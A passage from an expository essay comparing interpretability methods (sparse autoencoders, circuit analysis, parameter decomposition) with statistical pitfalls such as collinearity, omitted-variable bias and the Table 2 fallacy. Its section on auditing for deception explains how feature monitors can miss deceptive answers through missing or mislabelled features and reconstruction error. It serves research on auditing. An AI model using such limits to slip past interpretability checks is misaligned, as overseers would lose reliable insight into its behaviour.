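Many of the unshared features had poor descriptions, but some had good ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that another SAE would contain the same feature.

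Some SAEs are more stable. Earlier researchers, using smaller dictionaries and an older design that penalises total activity, found that over 90% of features were shared in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between SAEs of the older design than between those of the newer TopK design, which keeps only the k most active features on each token.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. With the older design, 81% were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but the SAE reconstructed 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. As with ridge regression, greater stability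 came with a somewhat worse fit. A third design, JumpReLU, was more stable than TopK and reconstructed the activations equally well, although about 40% of its features still weren't stable.

Differences between seeds do not prove non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classes them as estimation error and uses "non-identifiability" only for incompatible explanations that fit equally well. If the differences arose only because training stopped too soon, longer training should reduce them. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at around 8%. This makes short training less likely to be the whole explanation.

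Their analysis suggests another cause, similar to the problem with the two age columns. Several features may lie in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features, and an SAE has to choose directions within it. In a plane, for example, the point 3 units across and 4 units up is also 4.95 units along one diagonal and 0.71 along the other. Both descriptions locate the point exactly, and the plane does not determine which pair of axes to use.

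Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 of the features in a single plane. With every seed, SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features from one seed spanned much the same space as those from another.

This finding offers limited reassurance, because the shared space in GPT-2 is so large that knowing a feature lies within it doesn't narrow the feature down much. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The researchers also caution that some features may be unstable for other reasons.

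The unstable features had little effect on average. Because they were active less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones, and this still harmed the model's predictions less. Most responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. But an auditor can't safely ignore them, because a feature that matters only after a rare phrase would also have little effect on average.

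### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

The researcher also has to choose how many features an SAE should have. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a larger SAE just contains more of the same basic units. When they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some could replace a similar existing feature, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information.

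Small dictionaries are incomplete, but the entries in large ones are not basic units. Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the feature directions of other SAEs, and found that features in a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. A feature for Einstein, for instance, might break down into features for scientists, fame and Germany. Leask and colleagues advise researchers either to look for another method or to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

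An auditor who reports that a model has "a feature for" something should therefore state the dictionary size and how many seeds the feature appeared in.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Circuits are harder to compare because nobody can list all the possible circuits in a large network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could check nearly every possible circuit. Their first example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

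They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR, and 85 circuits did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in all. For example, a circuit could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These describe different intermediate steps, so they can't both be right about what a given neuron computes.

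The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for a place in the network where it might be running. To test a match, they changed an intermediate step of the algorithm to the value it would have had on another input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the two still gave the same output. They tried two algorithms and found 159 placements that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

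When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. None of the networks had only one. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not narrow them to one either.

XOR may be too easy a test, because a circuit has to get only four inputs right, apart from some random noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but it showed no clear further drop beyond four gates. A language model has to compute vastly more, which may rule out many explanations, but it also has vastly more neurons. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few small layers alone.

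*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two causes of such results. The tests may be too weak to distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one, or the network may really contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. If there are several, a researcher who insists on finding the one true circuit is making a mistake. (Spare mechanisms can also hide the effect of an ablation, which is a problem for the next sections.)

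### Splitting the weights into parts

Adversarial parameter decomposition, called VPD in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), is the main attempt to find parts of a network that are not arbitrary. VPD divides up the network's weights, so every part belongs to the original network, whereas SAEs divide up activations.

VPD has two predecessors. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) showed that the idea could recover known mechanisms in toy networks, but its version needed a lot of compute and was hard to tune. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute by using smaller parts and removing them by random amounts. VPD adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging removals.

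VPD trains the parts to have four properties. The first, parameter faithfulness, means that the parts add up to the original weights. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, plus a small remainder that makes the sum exact. A subcomponent measures how strongly the activations point in one direction, then outputs a proportional amount in another direction.

Parameter faithfulness alone leaves the parts almost completely undetermined, just as infinitely many pairs of coefficients add up to 0.8. Even a matrix that passes on two numbers unchanged can be split into two parts, one for each axis, using any pair of perpendicular axes, so the other properties have to narrow the choice.

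Minimality means that the network should need as few subcomponents as possible on any one input. A second network uses the activations to assign each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. Training penalises high values, which pushes g towards 0 for subcomponents the model doesn't need.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the requirement that the parts rated unimportant really are unimportant. During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

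m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 (complete removal) to 1 (no change). With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, m is 0.6. The model's output should stay nearly the same whatever the values of r.

Two large parts may cancel, as the two thermometer terms did. If VPD only removed all the unimportant parts together, both would seem unimportant, even though removing just one would change the output a great deal. VPD therefore also tests partial and uneven removals. It sets some values of r at random and uses the adversary to find others that change the output as much as possible. Random values test typical removals but can easily miss the rare combination that changes the output most.

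An unrestricted adversary would be too strict, however. Suppose a model has 100 unused parts, of which half add 0.1 to a logit and half subtract 0.1. Random removals typically change the logit by about 0.3, but an adversary that keeps only the positive parts changes it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count such noise as part of the mechanism, so they make the adversary use the same values of r for many texts at once. It then has to find faults that affect more than one input.

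The last property, simplicity, limits how much each subcomponent does. Each subcomponent reads from only one direction and writes to only one, and a further penalty in VPD favors splitting any subcomponent that has two unrelated functions.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Many have recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to opening brackets.

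The explanation is far from complete. When the model used only the subcomponents that had any importance at each token, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The adversary was also much more successful when it searched for longer. The KL divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps but 25 after 160, so some combinations of parts rated unimportant have a large effect on the output.

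### Whether different runs find the same parts

VPD does much better than SAE-like methods at avoiding feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. The adversary discourages splitting because, if VPD made a separate part for every training text, the parts for other texts would interfere when the adversary switched them on.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times its usual number of available subcomponents. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time and left the rest inactive. For transcoders, the number of active features grew almost in line with the size of the dictionary. The researchers also compared small and large decompositions directly. In the small transcoder, 57% of features had more than one match in the large one, a sign of splitting, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents for VPD. (The 2.7%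 is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD's parts had few close matches of any kind between runs.)

The number of parts can be stable even if the parts themselves differ. Bushnaq and colleagues also ran VPD with different seeds, found the closest match in the other run for each part, and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Parts compared | Average cosine with the closest match |
|---|---|
| Transcoder features, usual training | 0.81 |
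| Transcoder features, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| VPD, directions that subcomponents read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions that subcomponents write | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |

The directions VPD finds with different random seeds match about as well as those of transcoders trained in a comparable way, and far better than chance, but much less well than those of ordinary transcoders. So although VPD has made progress on the problem of dictionary size, its directions still depend on the seed.

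Goodfire, the company behind the method, writes in its *Paper Summary* that parts with the four properties would make it "confident that we've found real, computational structure". Bushnaq and colleagues are more careful in the full paper, where they say that a network may have a whole space of equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness probably matters more than getting the same parts every time. If they are right, a list of parts from one run is only one of the possible descriptions of the network.

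### When a unique explanation is unnecessary

Perhaps an auditor doesn't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider this reply to their own results, and suggest that explanations could be good enough if they help people predict and control a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit (an equivalence class) instead of picking one arbitrarily. If every explanation in the set implies the same answer to the safety question, the auditor can answer it without choosing between them.

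The age columns show when this works. All the models agree that the predicted stay rises by 0.8 days per decade of a patient's age. But suppose a clerk enters 50 instead of 70 in the second column for a 70-year-old. The model with coefficients (0.8, 0) still predicts 4.6 days, the one with (0.4, 0.4) predicts 3.8, and the one with (10.8, −10) predicts 24.6. The models agreed on every patient in the database because the two columns always matched there, but they don't match for this patient.

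The reply is strongest for proofs about a network's outputs, such as the accuracy bounds of Gross and colleagues. A valid proof holds even if another explanation would have worked too, because its result is about the network and not about the explanation.

The reply can also work for control. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that responds to the first characters of emoticons, and edited what it writes so that the model completes them all as surprised faces. The edit worked, whether or not a different seed would have produced the same subcomponent, and the researchers could measure its side effects directly. (They had picked a favourable example, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects.)

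Removing a dangerous behaviour is harder. All 85 circuits for XOR reproduce the network's outputs, but they don't all contain the same neurons. An auditor who found one circuit and disabled it might expect the behaviour to stop, but the existence of another circuit could mean that the rest of the network can still produce it. The auditor would have to test the altered network, and the test would cover only the inputs that someone thought to try.

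The reply is hardest to use for showing that something is absent. Suppose that a feature for deception appears in 20% of SAEs, independently for each seed. One SAE would miss it 80% of the time, ten would all miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and 20 would all miss it about 1% of the time. Using more seeds is therefore an easy improvement. But if the network represents deception in a way that no SAE of that design can capture, every one of them will miss it. The reply requires agreement among all the explanations that fit, and ten runs of one method are a small and rather uniform sample of those.

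An auditor also can't make explanations agree by running fewer tests, because that only lets more of them pass. Asking a less detailed question can help. For example, the answer to whether some part of the network responds to being tested may be the same in every dictionary, even if the feature that responds is different.

The analogy with regression is close here, but in a linear regression, statisticians can use the correlations between the inputs to calculate which combinations of coefficients the data determine well. Nobody can yet do this for the features or circuits of a large language model, so an auditor usually can't tell whether undiscovered explanations would lead to the same conclusion. But when two activations always rise and fall together, a researcher can at least change one and leave the other alone.

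## Variables and features left out

The effects of correlated inputs are hard to separate even when a model includes them all. If one is left out, least squares assigns part of its effect to the remaining inputs. Their coefficients can then have the wrong size or even the wrong sign, however large the dataset.

### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose a school gives extra tutoring to pupils who did badly in an earlier test. A pupil's exam mark y depends on weekly hours of tutoring, x, and on the earlier score, z:

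y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂z + noise

The earlier score is a confounder because it affects both how much tutoring pupils get and how well they do in the exam. Now suppose that the person fitting the model doesn't have the earlier scores. We can describe how they vary with tutoring by a second line:

z = a + dx + remainder

Here d is the slope of z on x, and the remainder is uncorrelated with x. Substituting for z gives

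y = (b₀ + b₂a) + (b₁ + b₂d)x + (b₂ × remainder + noise)

The last bracket is uncorrelated with x, so regressing y on x alone gives x a coefficient of b₁ + b₂d, apart from sampling error. Statisticians call b₂d the omitted-variable bias. It is the coefficient of z times the slope of z on x, so it is zero only if z has no effect on y or is uncorrelated with x.

Let each hour of tutoring add 1 mark, and each point on the earlier test add 2 marks. Let each extra hour of tutoring go with an earlier score 0.8 points lower. The short regression then gives

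1 + 2 × (−0.8) = −0.6

Tutoring helps every pupil, but the coefficient on it is negative.

An auditor couldn't tell from the printed model that a variable was missing. With enough pupils, the standard error on −0.6 would be tiny. The residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted marks, wouldn't help either, because least squares always makes them uncorrelated with x. A school where tutoring really did lower marks by 0.6 per hour could produce exactly the same data on tutoring and marks.

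The model would still predict marks well as long as the school kept choosing pupils for tutoring in the same way. But if the head cancelled an hour of tutoring for everyone, expecting marks to rise by 0.6, marks would fall by 1.

Adding one more confounder to a regression can make a coefficient less accurate. Suppose that pupils with more tutoring also get more help from their parents, and that leaving out this help adds a bias of +1.6. This cancels the bias of −1.6 from leaving out earlier scores, so the short regression gives the correct coefficient of 1. Adding the earlier scores to the model would then change the coefficient to 2.6, assuming that scores and parental help are otherwise unrelated.

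### Vitamin C and heart disease

In 2001 EPIC-Norfolk, a British cohort study, reported that people with more vitamin C in their blood were less likely to die of coronary heart disease. A cohort study follows people over time without deciding what they eat or take. The Heart Protection Study randomly assigned 20,536 people at high risk to antioxidant vitamins or a placebo, and the vitamins raised average blood vitamin C by 15.7 micromoles per litre. In 2004 Debbie Lawlor and colleagues, including Davey Smith, compared the two studies' results for a difference in vitamin C of that size. *Use of genetic markers and gene-diet interactions for interrogating population-level causal influences* (Davey Smith, 2010) gives the estimates. A relative risk below 1 means that people with more vitamin C had a lower risk.

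| Evidence | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort, men, adjusted for age | 0.72 | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| Cohort, men, adjusted for six more factors | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.95 |
| Cohort, women, adjusted for age | 0.63 | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Cohort, women, adjusted for six more factors | 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.90 |
| Randomised trial | 1.06 | 0.95 to 1.16 |

The six factors were blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index, smoking, diabetes and use of vitamin supplements. Adjusting for them hardly changed the estimates, so the association looked robust.

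In *Vitamin C is not associated with coronary heart disease risk*, Lawlor, Ebrahim and colleagues looked for a confounder in people's social background. They used a study of 4,286 British women aged 60 to 79, which had ten measures of social position across life, such as the father's occupation and whether the childhood home had a bathroom and hot water. Women with more vitamin C were less likely to smoke, to be obese or to have grown up in poor homes.

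Among these women, the same difference in vitamin C was associated with a relative risk of 0.88. Adjusting for the factors used in the earlier cohort changed it to 0.90, and adding the measures of social background changed it to 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.05. This doesn't exclude a small benefit, but Davey Smith points out that imprecise measurement of the confounders, or a few missing ones, could easily account for the remaining association.

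The cohort's investigators, led by Kay-Tee Khaw, objected that each of these confounders was too weak to explain such a strong association. In their published reply, *Observational versus randomised trial evidence* (2004), Lawlor and colleagues calculated what the confounders would do together. If their effects multiply, they predict an odds ratio of 0.60 between the quarter of women with the most vitamin C and the quarter with the least, even if vitamin C does nothing. Weak effects can add up to this quite easily, since ten factors that each contribute an odds ratio of 0.95 give 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. (The prediction would be too strong if some of the factors overlap and the calculation counted the same effect twice.)

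Khaw and colleagues also suggested that vitamin C was just a marker for eating fruit and vegetables. But vitamin C in the blood is only loosely related to diet, so the true effect of diet would have to be much larger than the association. According to the reply, one extra serving of fruit a day would have to cut deaths from heart disease by 69 to 90% in men and 77 to 94% in women. That is more than people could achieve by avoiding every major known risk factor, so confounding seems the better explanation.

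Cohort studies do not always go this wrong. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* reports that systematic reviews generally find good agreement between observational studies and trials, although large differences in effect size are common. But a reader who had only the 2001 results could not have known whether a trial would agree with them.

### Sensitivity analysis

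Researchers who cannot run a trial can still assess how much an omitted variable might matter. Economists often do this informally by adding the controls they have and checking whether the coefficient changes. Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, shows that they also need to check how much the controls raise R². Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the coefficient is stable because there is little confounding or because the controls measure the confounder poorly and explain little of the outcome.

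Let c₀ and R₀ be the coefficient and R² before adding the controls, and c₁ and R₁ the values afterwards. Oster's simplest formula is

adjusted coefficient ≈ c₁ − δ × (c₀ − c₁) × (Rmax − R₁) / (R₁ − R₀)

The researcher has to supply two numbers that the data don't contain. Rmax is the R² the regression would have if it included every confounder. δ compares how strongly the omitted and the recorded confounders are related to the input, and it equals 1 when they are equally related.

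Suppose that in two studies the coefficient falls from 1.0 to 0.9 when researchers add controls. In one of them R² rises from 0.10 to 0.50, and in the other it rises from 0.10 to 0.12. With δ = 1 and Rmax = 0.6, the adjusted coefficients are

0.9 − 0.1 × (0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.88

0.9 − 0.1 × (0.48 / 0.02) = −1.5

The coefficients were equally stable, but only one of them keeps its sign.

Oster collected 76 results from 27 well-cited economics papers that had argued from stable coefficients, and found that only two of the papers mentioned the change in R². As a rule of thumb, Oster suggests setting Rmax to 1.3 times R₁, because at least 90% of results from randomised studies would survive that test. About 45% of the non-randomised results survived it. In the study where R² rose only to 0.12, the rule lowers Rmax from 0.6 to 0.156, which changes the adjusted coefficient from −1.5 to +0.72. The data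 can't determine which value of Rmax is right.

δ is also hard to choose. Among the British women, the usual controls changed the relative risk by 0.02 and social background changed it by another 0.05, so the recorded factors were a poor guide to the missing ones. Researchers often report the δ that would reduce a coefficient to zero, and treat a value above 1 as reassuring. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) proves that a δ of 1 or less is enough to allow the opposite sign, although the proof relies on extremely large biases.

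Epidemiologists more often use the E-value, from VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. It is the smallest strength of confounding that could fully explain an association. Let p be the most that the omitted confounders multiply the risk of the outcome, and let q be the most by which they differ in frequency between the two groups. They can then change the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

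pq / (p + q − 1)

If p and q are equal, setting this factor equal to the observed risk ratio RR and solving gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio below 1, the researcher first takes its inverse.

VanderWeele and Ding discuss a study in which formula-fed babies were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed babies. The study had not adjusted for smoking. If smoking multiplied the risk of death by 4, and formula-feeding mothers were twice as likely to smoke as breastfeeding mothers, confounding by smoking could account for a factor of at most 4 × 2 / 5 = 1.6, leaving a risk ratio of about 2.4. The E-value is 7.3, so only very strong confounding could explain the whole association.

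The cohort's relative risk of 0.70 for men has an E-value of 2.2. No single missed confounder has to be that strong, because p and q can describe many confounders together, and the reply to Khaw suggests that a large number of weak ones was enough. The E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1 is only 1.3.

The E-value makes no assumption about how many confounders there are or how common they are. It doesn't cover other problems, such as measurement error or a biased sample. It measures how much confounding would be needed to explain away an association, but not how likely that much confounding is. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes calculating this probability instead, but the answer depends partly on the researcher's prior beliefs about unmeasured variables.

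### Feature hedging

A sparse autoencoder has a similar problem when its dictionary has fewer features than the network has concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a feature for one concept then absorbs part of any correlated concept that has no feature of its own.

They made artificial activations from two concepts, A and B, whose directions are at right angles. Then they trained an SAE with room for only one feature, and varied how often B appeared with and without A.

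| Chance of B with A | Chance of B without A | Slope of B on A | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | A only |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | A plus some B |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A plus some B |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A minus some B |

The algebra is almost the same as for the school. Write each activation as s₁A + s₂B, where s₁ is 1 if A is present and 0 otherwise, and s₂ does the same for B. If the feature is active exactly when A is present, the SAE reduces its squared error most by writing the direction

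A + dB

where d is the slope of s₂ on s₁. This is b₁ + b₂d, with directions in place of numbers. The constants match too. When A and B were independent, the feature was correct but the SAE's constant included 0.2 of B, just as leaving out an uncorrelated variable changes only a regression's intercept.

The formula matches the trained feature closely but not exactly, because an SAE also learns when its feature should be active. When B appeared only with A, the formula gives 0.2 of B, but the trained feature contained about a quarter as much B as A. It had also learned to detect B, so it was more active when both were present. If an SAE has to detect and write along the same direction, the best mixture is 0.24. A high enough penalty for using too many features removed the mixing when the concepts had a weak positive correlation, but not when the correlation was negative.

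When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second feature, it recovered A and B correctly even though they were still correlated. Similarly, a regression that includes the earlier test scores gives the right coefficient for tutoring.

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so the researchers used a test similar to the economists' check for stable coefficients. They added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued the training, and measured how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones, beyond what chance would produce. They ran the test on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features. This excess movement was far larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it didn't reach zero at any size.

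They also added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The existing feature that lost the most along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets. As in economics, such a test covers only the features someone added and gives little information about those still missing.

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but increases another fault, called absorption. For example, a feature for American cities may stay inactive for New York and Detroit because those cities have their own features. Chanin and colleagues found a training method that balances the two faults and improves most test scores, but they don't expect it to remove either completely.

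### Confounding inside a network

Networks can also have confounders in the ordinary sense. Suppose an activation predicts when a model will refuse a request. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a different concept in an earlier layer could be causing both the activation and the refusal. Observation alone can't rule this out, but setting the activation directly breaks its link with the earlier concept, as random assignment did for vitamin C.

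Hedging makes such experiments harder to interpret. Suppose a feature meant to represent A points along A + 0.2B. Increasing it by 10 units adds 10 units of A and 2 units of B. If each unit of B affects the output five times as much as a unit of A, half the change comes from B. The experiment correctly measures the feature's effect, but a researcher would be wrong to attribute all of it to A.

### What the dictionary leaves over

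An SAE's reconstruction error is the network's activation minus the SAE's reconstruction of it. This error is often substantial. Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, for example, missed 11% of the variation. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

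Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear formula based on the original activation could predict about half of an SAE's error vector, and more than 90% of its size. Auditors therefore have less reason to ignore the error than if it were random noise, and they may be able to tell which inputs a dictionary covers badly. Larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same passages of text as smaller ones, so adding features may not fill the gaps. The part of the error that the formula couldn't predict may differ in kind. A better way of choosing which features to activate reduced this part only very slightly, while using the SAE outputs from earlier layers reduced it more.

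Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, also have an unexplained remainder. For a single prompt, an attribution graph traces how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The features come from transcoders, which do not reproduce the network exactly, so the researchers add error nodes to make up the difference. The graph shows how much an error node affects later features, but not what it represents or what caused it.

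If error nodes supply 20% of the input to the features at each of four steps, only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the influence on the answer traces back to the prompt through named features. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### When no harmful feature is active

An auditor might watch a model's features while the model works, see that no feature labelled as deception is active, and conclude that the model isn't deceiving anyone. This follows only if the dictionary has a feature for the kind of deception in question and someone has labelled it correctly. The feature must also be active every time the concept is present, which absorption can prevent. The deception must also depend on that concept in the layers the auditor is watching, and not on something in the reconstruction error.

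Suppose each of these four conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The auditor would then detect 0.9⁴, or 66%, of deceptive answers. If 1% of answers are deceptive and there are no false alarms, the share among answers that raise no alarm is

(0.01 × 0.34) / (0.01 × 0.34 + 0.99) ≈ 0.35%

The check has removed about two-thirds of the risk, so it is well worth doing. But the calculation depends on the detection rate, which auditors usually don't know for faults that nobody planted.

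A high reconstruction score doesn't provide that rate. Suppose a concept appears in one token in a million and, when it does, adds as much variation as a whole typical activation. It accounts for only a millionth of the total variation. An SAE that reconstructs 99.99% of the variation leaves out a hundred times that much, so it could miss the concept entirely. Showing that the named features are complete enough for a safety claim therefore requires a limit on how much everything outside them could change the behaviour.

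Researchers have an advantage here over the school with the missing test scores. A regression's residual mixes the effects of omitted variables with noise, and nobody can recover the earlier scores from it. An SAE's error is a complete list of numbers that the network computed, 2,304 of them for each token in Gemma-2-2b. Researchers can delete the error or copy it into another run. If they have examples of the harmful behaviour, they can also train a simple classifier on the error to see whether it contains information the dictionary missed.

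Researchers can even compare the confounding needed to reverse a result with the amount present, which VanderWeele and Ding could not do because epidemiologists have no way to measure unobserved confounding. Suppose that on every prompt tested, a harmful answer's logit is 6 below that of a safe one, and the reconstruction error never changes the gap by more than 2. The unexplained part is then too small to reverse the choice on any of those prompts, whatever it represents. So the analogy with regression holds for the bias in a hedged feature, but not for the unexplained part, which researchers can measure on any prompt they run. Those measurements don't cover the other prompts that users will send.

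## Which intervention a parameter describes

Leaving out a confounder can give a coefficient the wrong sign, but including every available variable isn't always safer. Adding a variable can change which intervention a coefficient describes, because the coefficient then describes changing its own input with the added variable held fixed too. Someone who changes an input in the real world often can't hold the others fixed, and may not want to.

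### A variable between cause and outcome

Suppose a school allocates tutoring by lottery, so nothing about the pupils affects how much they get. Each weekly hour of tutoring adds 0.2 marks to a pupil's exam result directly. It also leads the pupil to do 0.5 more hours of homework, and each hour of homework adds 0.6 marks. Homework is a mediator, meaning a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. The direct effect of tutoring is 0.2 marks, the indirect effect through homework is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the total effect is

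0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5

A regression of marks on tutoring alone gives tutoring a coefficient of 0.5. If the model also includes homework, the coefficient falls to 0.2. Both coefficients are correct, provided that homework and marks have no common cause missing from the model. If the school offers everyone another hour of tutoring and lets pupils change how much homework they do, marks will rise by 0.5. They would rise by 0.2 only if the school also kept each pupil's homework the same. An auditor who had only the model with homework might recommend cancelling the tutoring because 0.2 marks seemed too little for the money, overlooking the 60% of the benefit that comes through homework.

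### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers usually describe the participants in their first table and print the results of a regression in their second. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake of reading every number in that second table as the same kind of effect. Their example is an imaginary study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over ten years. They draw a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another:

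- age → smoking, HIV and stroke
- smoking → HIV and stroke
- HIV → stroke

Age and smoking are confounders here, so the model has to include them. Its coefficient on HIV then gives the total effect of HIV on the log-odds of a stroke. But some of the effect of smoking in this diagram runs through HIV, which the model holds fixed, so the coefficient on smoking gives only a direct effect. The coefficient on age leaves out everything that age does through smoking or HIV. (Westreich and Greenland assume that strokes are rare, so non-collapsibility hardly matters.)

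They then add an unmeasured variable that affects only smoking and stroke, such as a stressful job. The coefficient on HIV is still right, because the job is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model holds fixed. The coefficient on smoking is now wrong, because it includes part of the job's effect. The coefficient on age is wrong too, even though the job is unrelated to age, because smoking is a collider (the school example below will make this clearer). So a model can be right for its intended purpose and still contain two coefficients that don't measure the effect of anything.

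The same happens if the researchers multiply HIV by smoking and add the product to the model. The product's coefficient correctly describes how the effect of HIV differs between smokers and non-smokers. But a smoker can't learn from it whether quitting would change that effect, because the difference may come from the job.

Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the coefficient that the study was designed to estimate, or fitting a separate model for each cause. If there is no unmeasured variable, a model with smoking and age but not HIV estimates the total effect of smoking, and a model with age alone estimates the total effect of age. They also suspect that some researchers, wanting a simple table, choose models that are less flexible and less valid than their software could easily fit.

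### Three million births

Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, measured how much the distinction matters in real data. They used records of 2,963,888 births in California from 2007 to 2012 to estimate how preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure, affects the risk of giving birth before 37 weeks. They fitted one model for preeclampsia, then a separate model for each of the other factors. The numbers are risk ratios.

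| Factor | Model designed for preeclampsia | Model designed for that factor |
|---|---|---|
| Preeclampsia | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Previous preterm birth | 3.56 | 3.91 |
| Alcohol abuse | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| Less than 12 years of education | 1.12 | 1.13 |

In the causal diagram, a previous preterm birth raises the risk of preeclampsia, so a model that holds preeclampsia fixed leaves out part of that earlier birth's effect. Removing preeclampsia from the model raises the risk ratio for a previous preterm birth by 10%. It also raises the risk ratio for alcohol abuse from 1.49 to 1.61, but drug abuse confounds that estimate. Including drug abuse lowers it to 1.15. The apparent extra risk from alcohol abuse therefore falls from 49% in the first model to 15% in the better one.

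The coefficient for education hardly changes, because in the diagram education has no effect on preeclampsia. The first model therefore contains two total effects. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial from DAGitty, a website for drawing causal diagrams, states that a reader can usually interpret at most one coefficient per model as a total effect, so this model is an exception.

Bandoli and colleagues acknowledge that a 10% change is modest, but point out that the gap could be much larger for other causes, and that someone planning a trial might rely on such a number to predict its result. All of these estimates also depend on the diagram, which assumes, for example, that drug abuse affects preeclampsia only through alcohol abuse. Bandoli and colleagues admit that this is perhaps unlikely. If the assumption is wrong, the 4.65 is confounded as well.

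### Smoking and COVID-19

A more consequential case comes from *OpenSAFELY* (Williamson, Walker and colleagues, 2020), which linked the medical records of 17,278,392 adults in England to 10,926 deaths from COVID-19 early in the pandemic. Its main model included age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, obesity and many illnesses. In that model, current smokers had a hazard ratio of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.97), meaning that at any given time they died of COVID-19 at 0.89 times the rate of similar people who had never smoked. If this were the total effect of smoking, smoking would have reduced the COVID-19 death rate by 11%.

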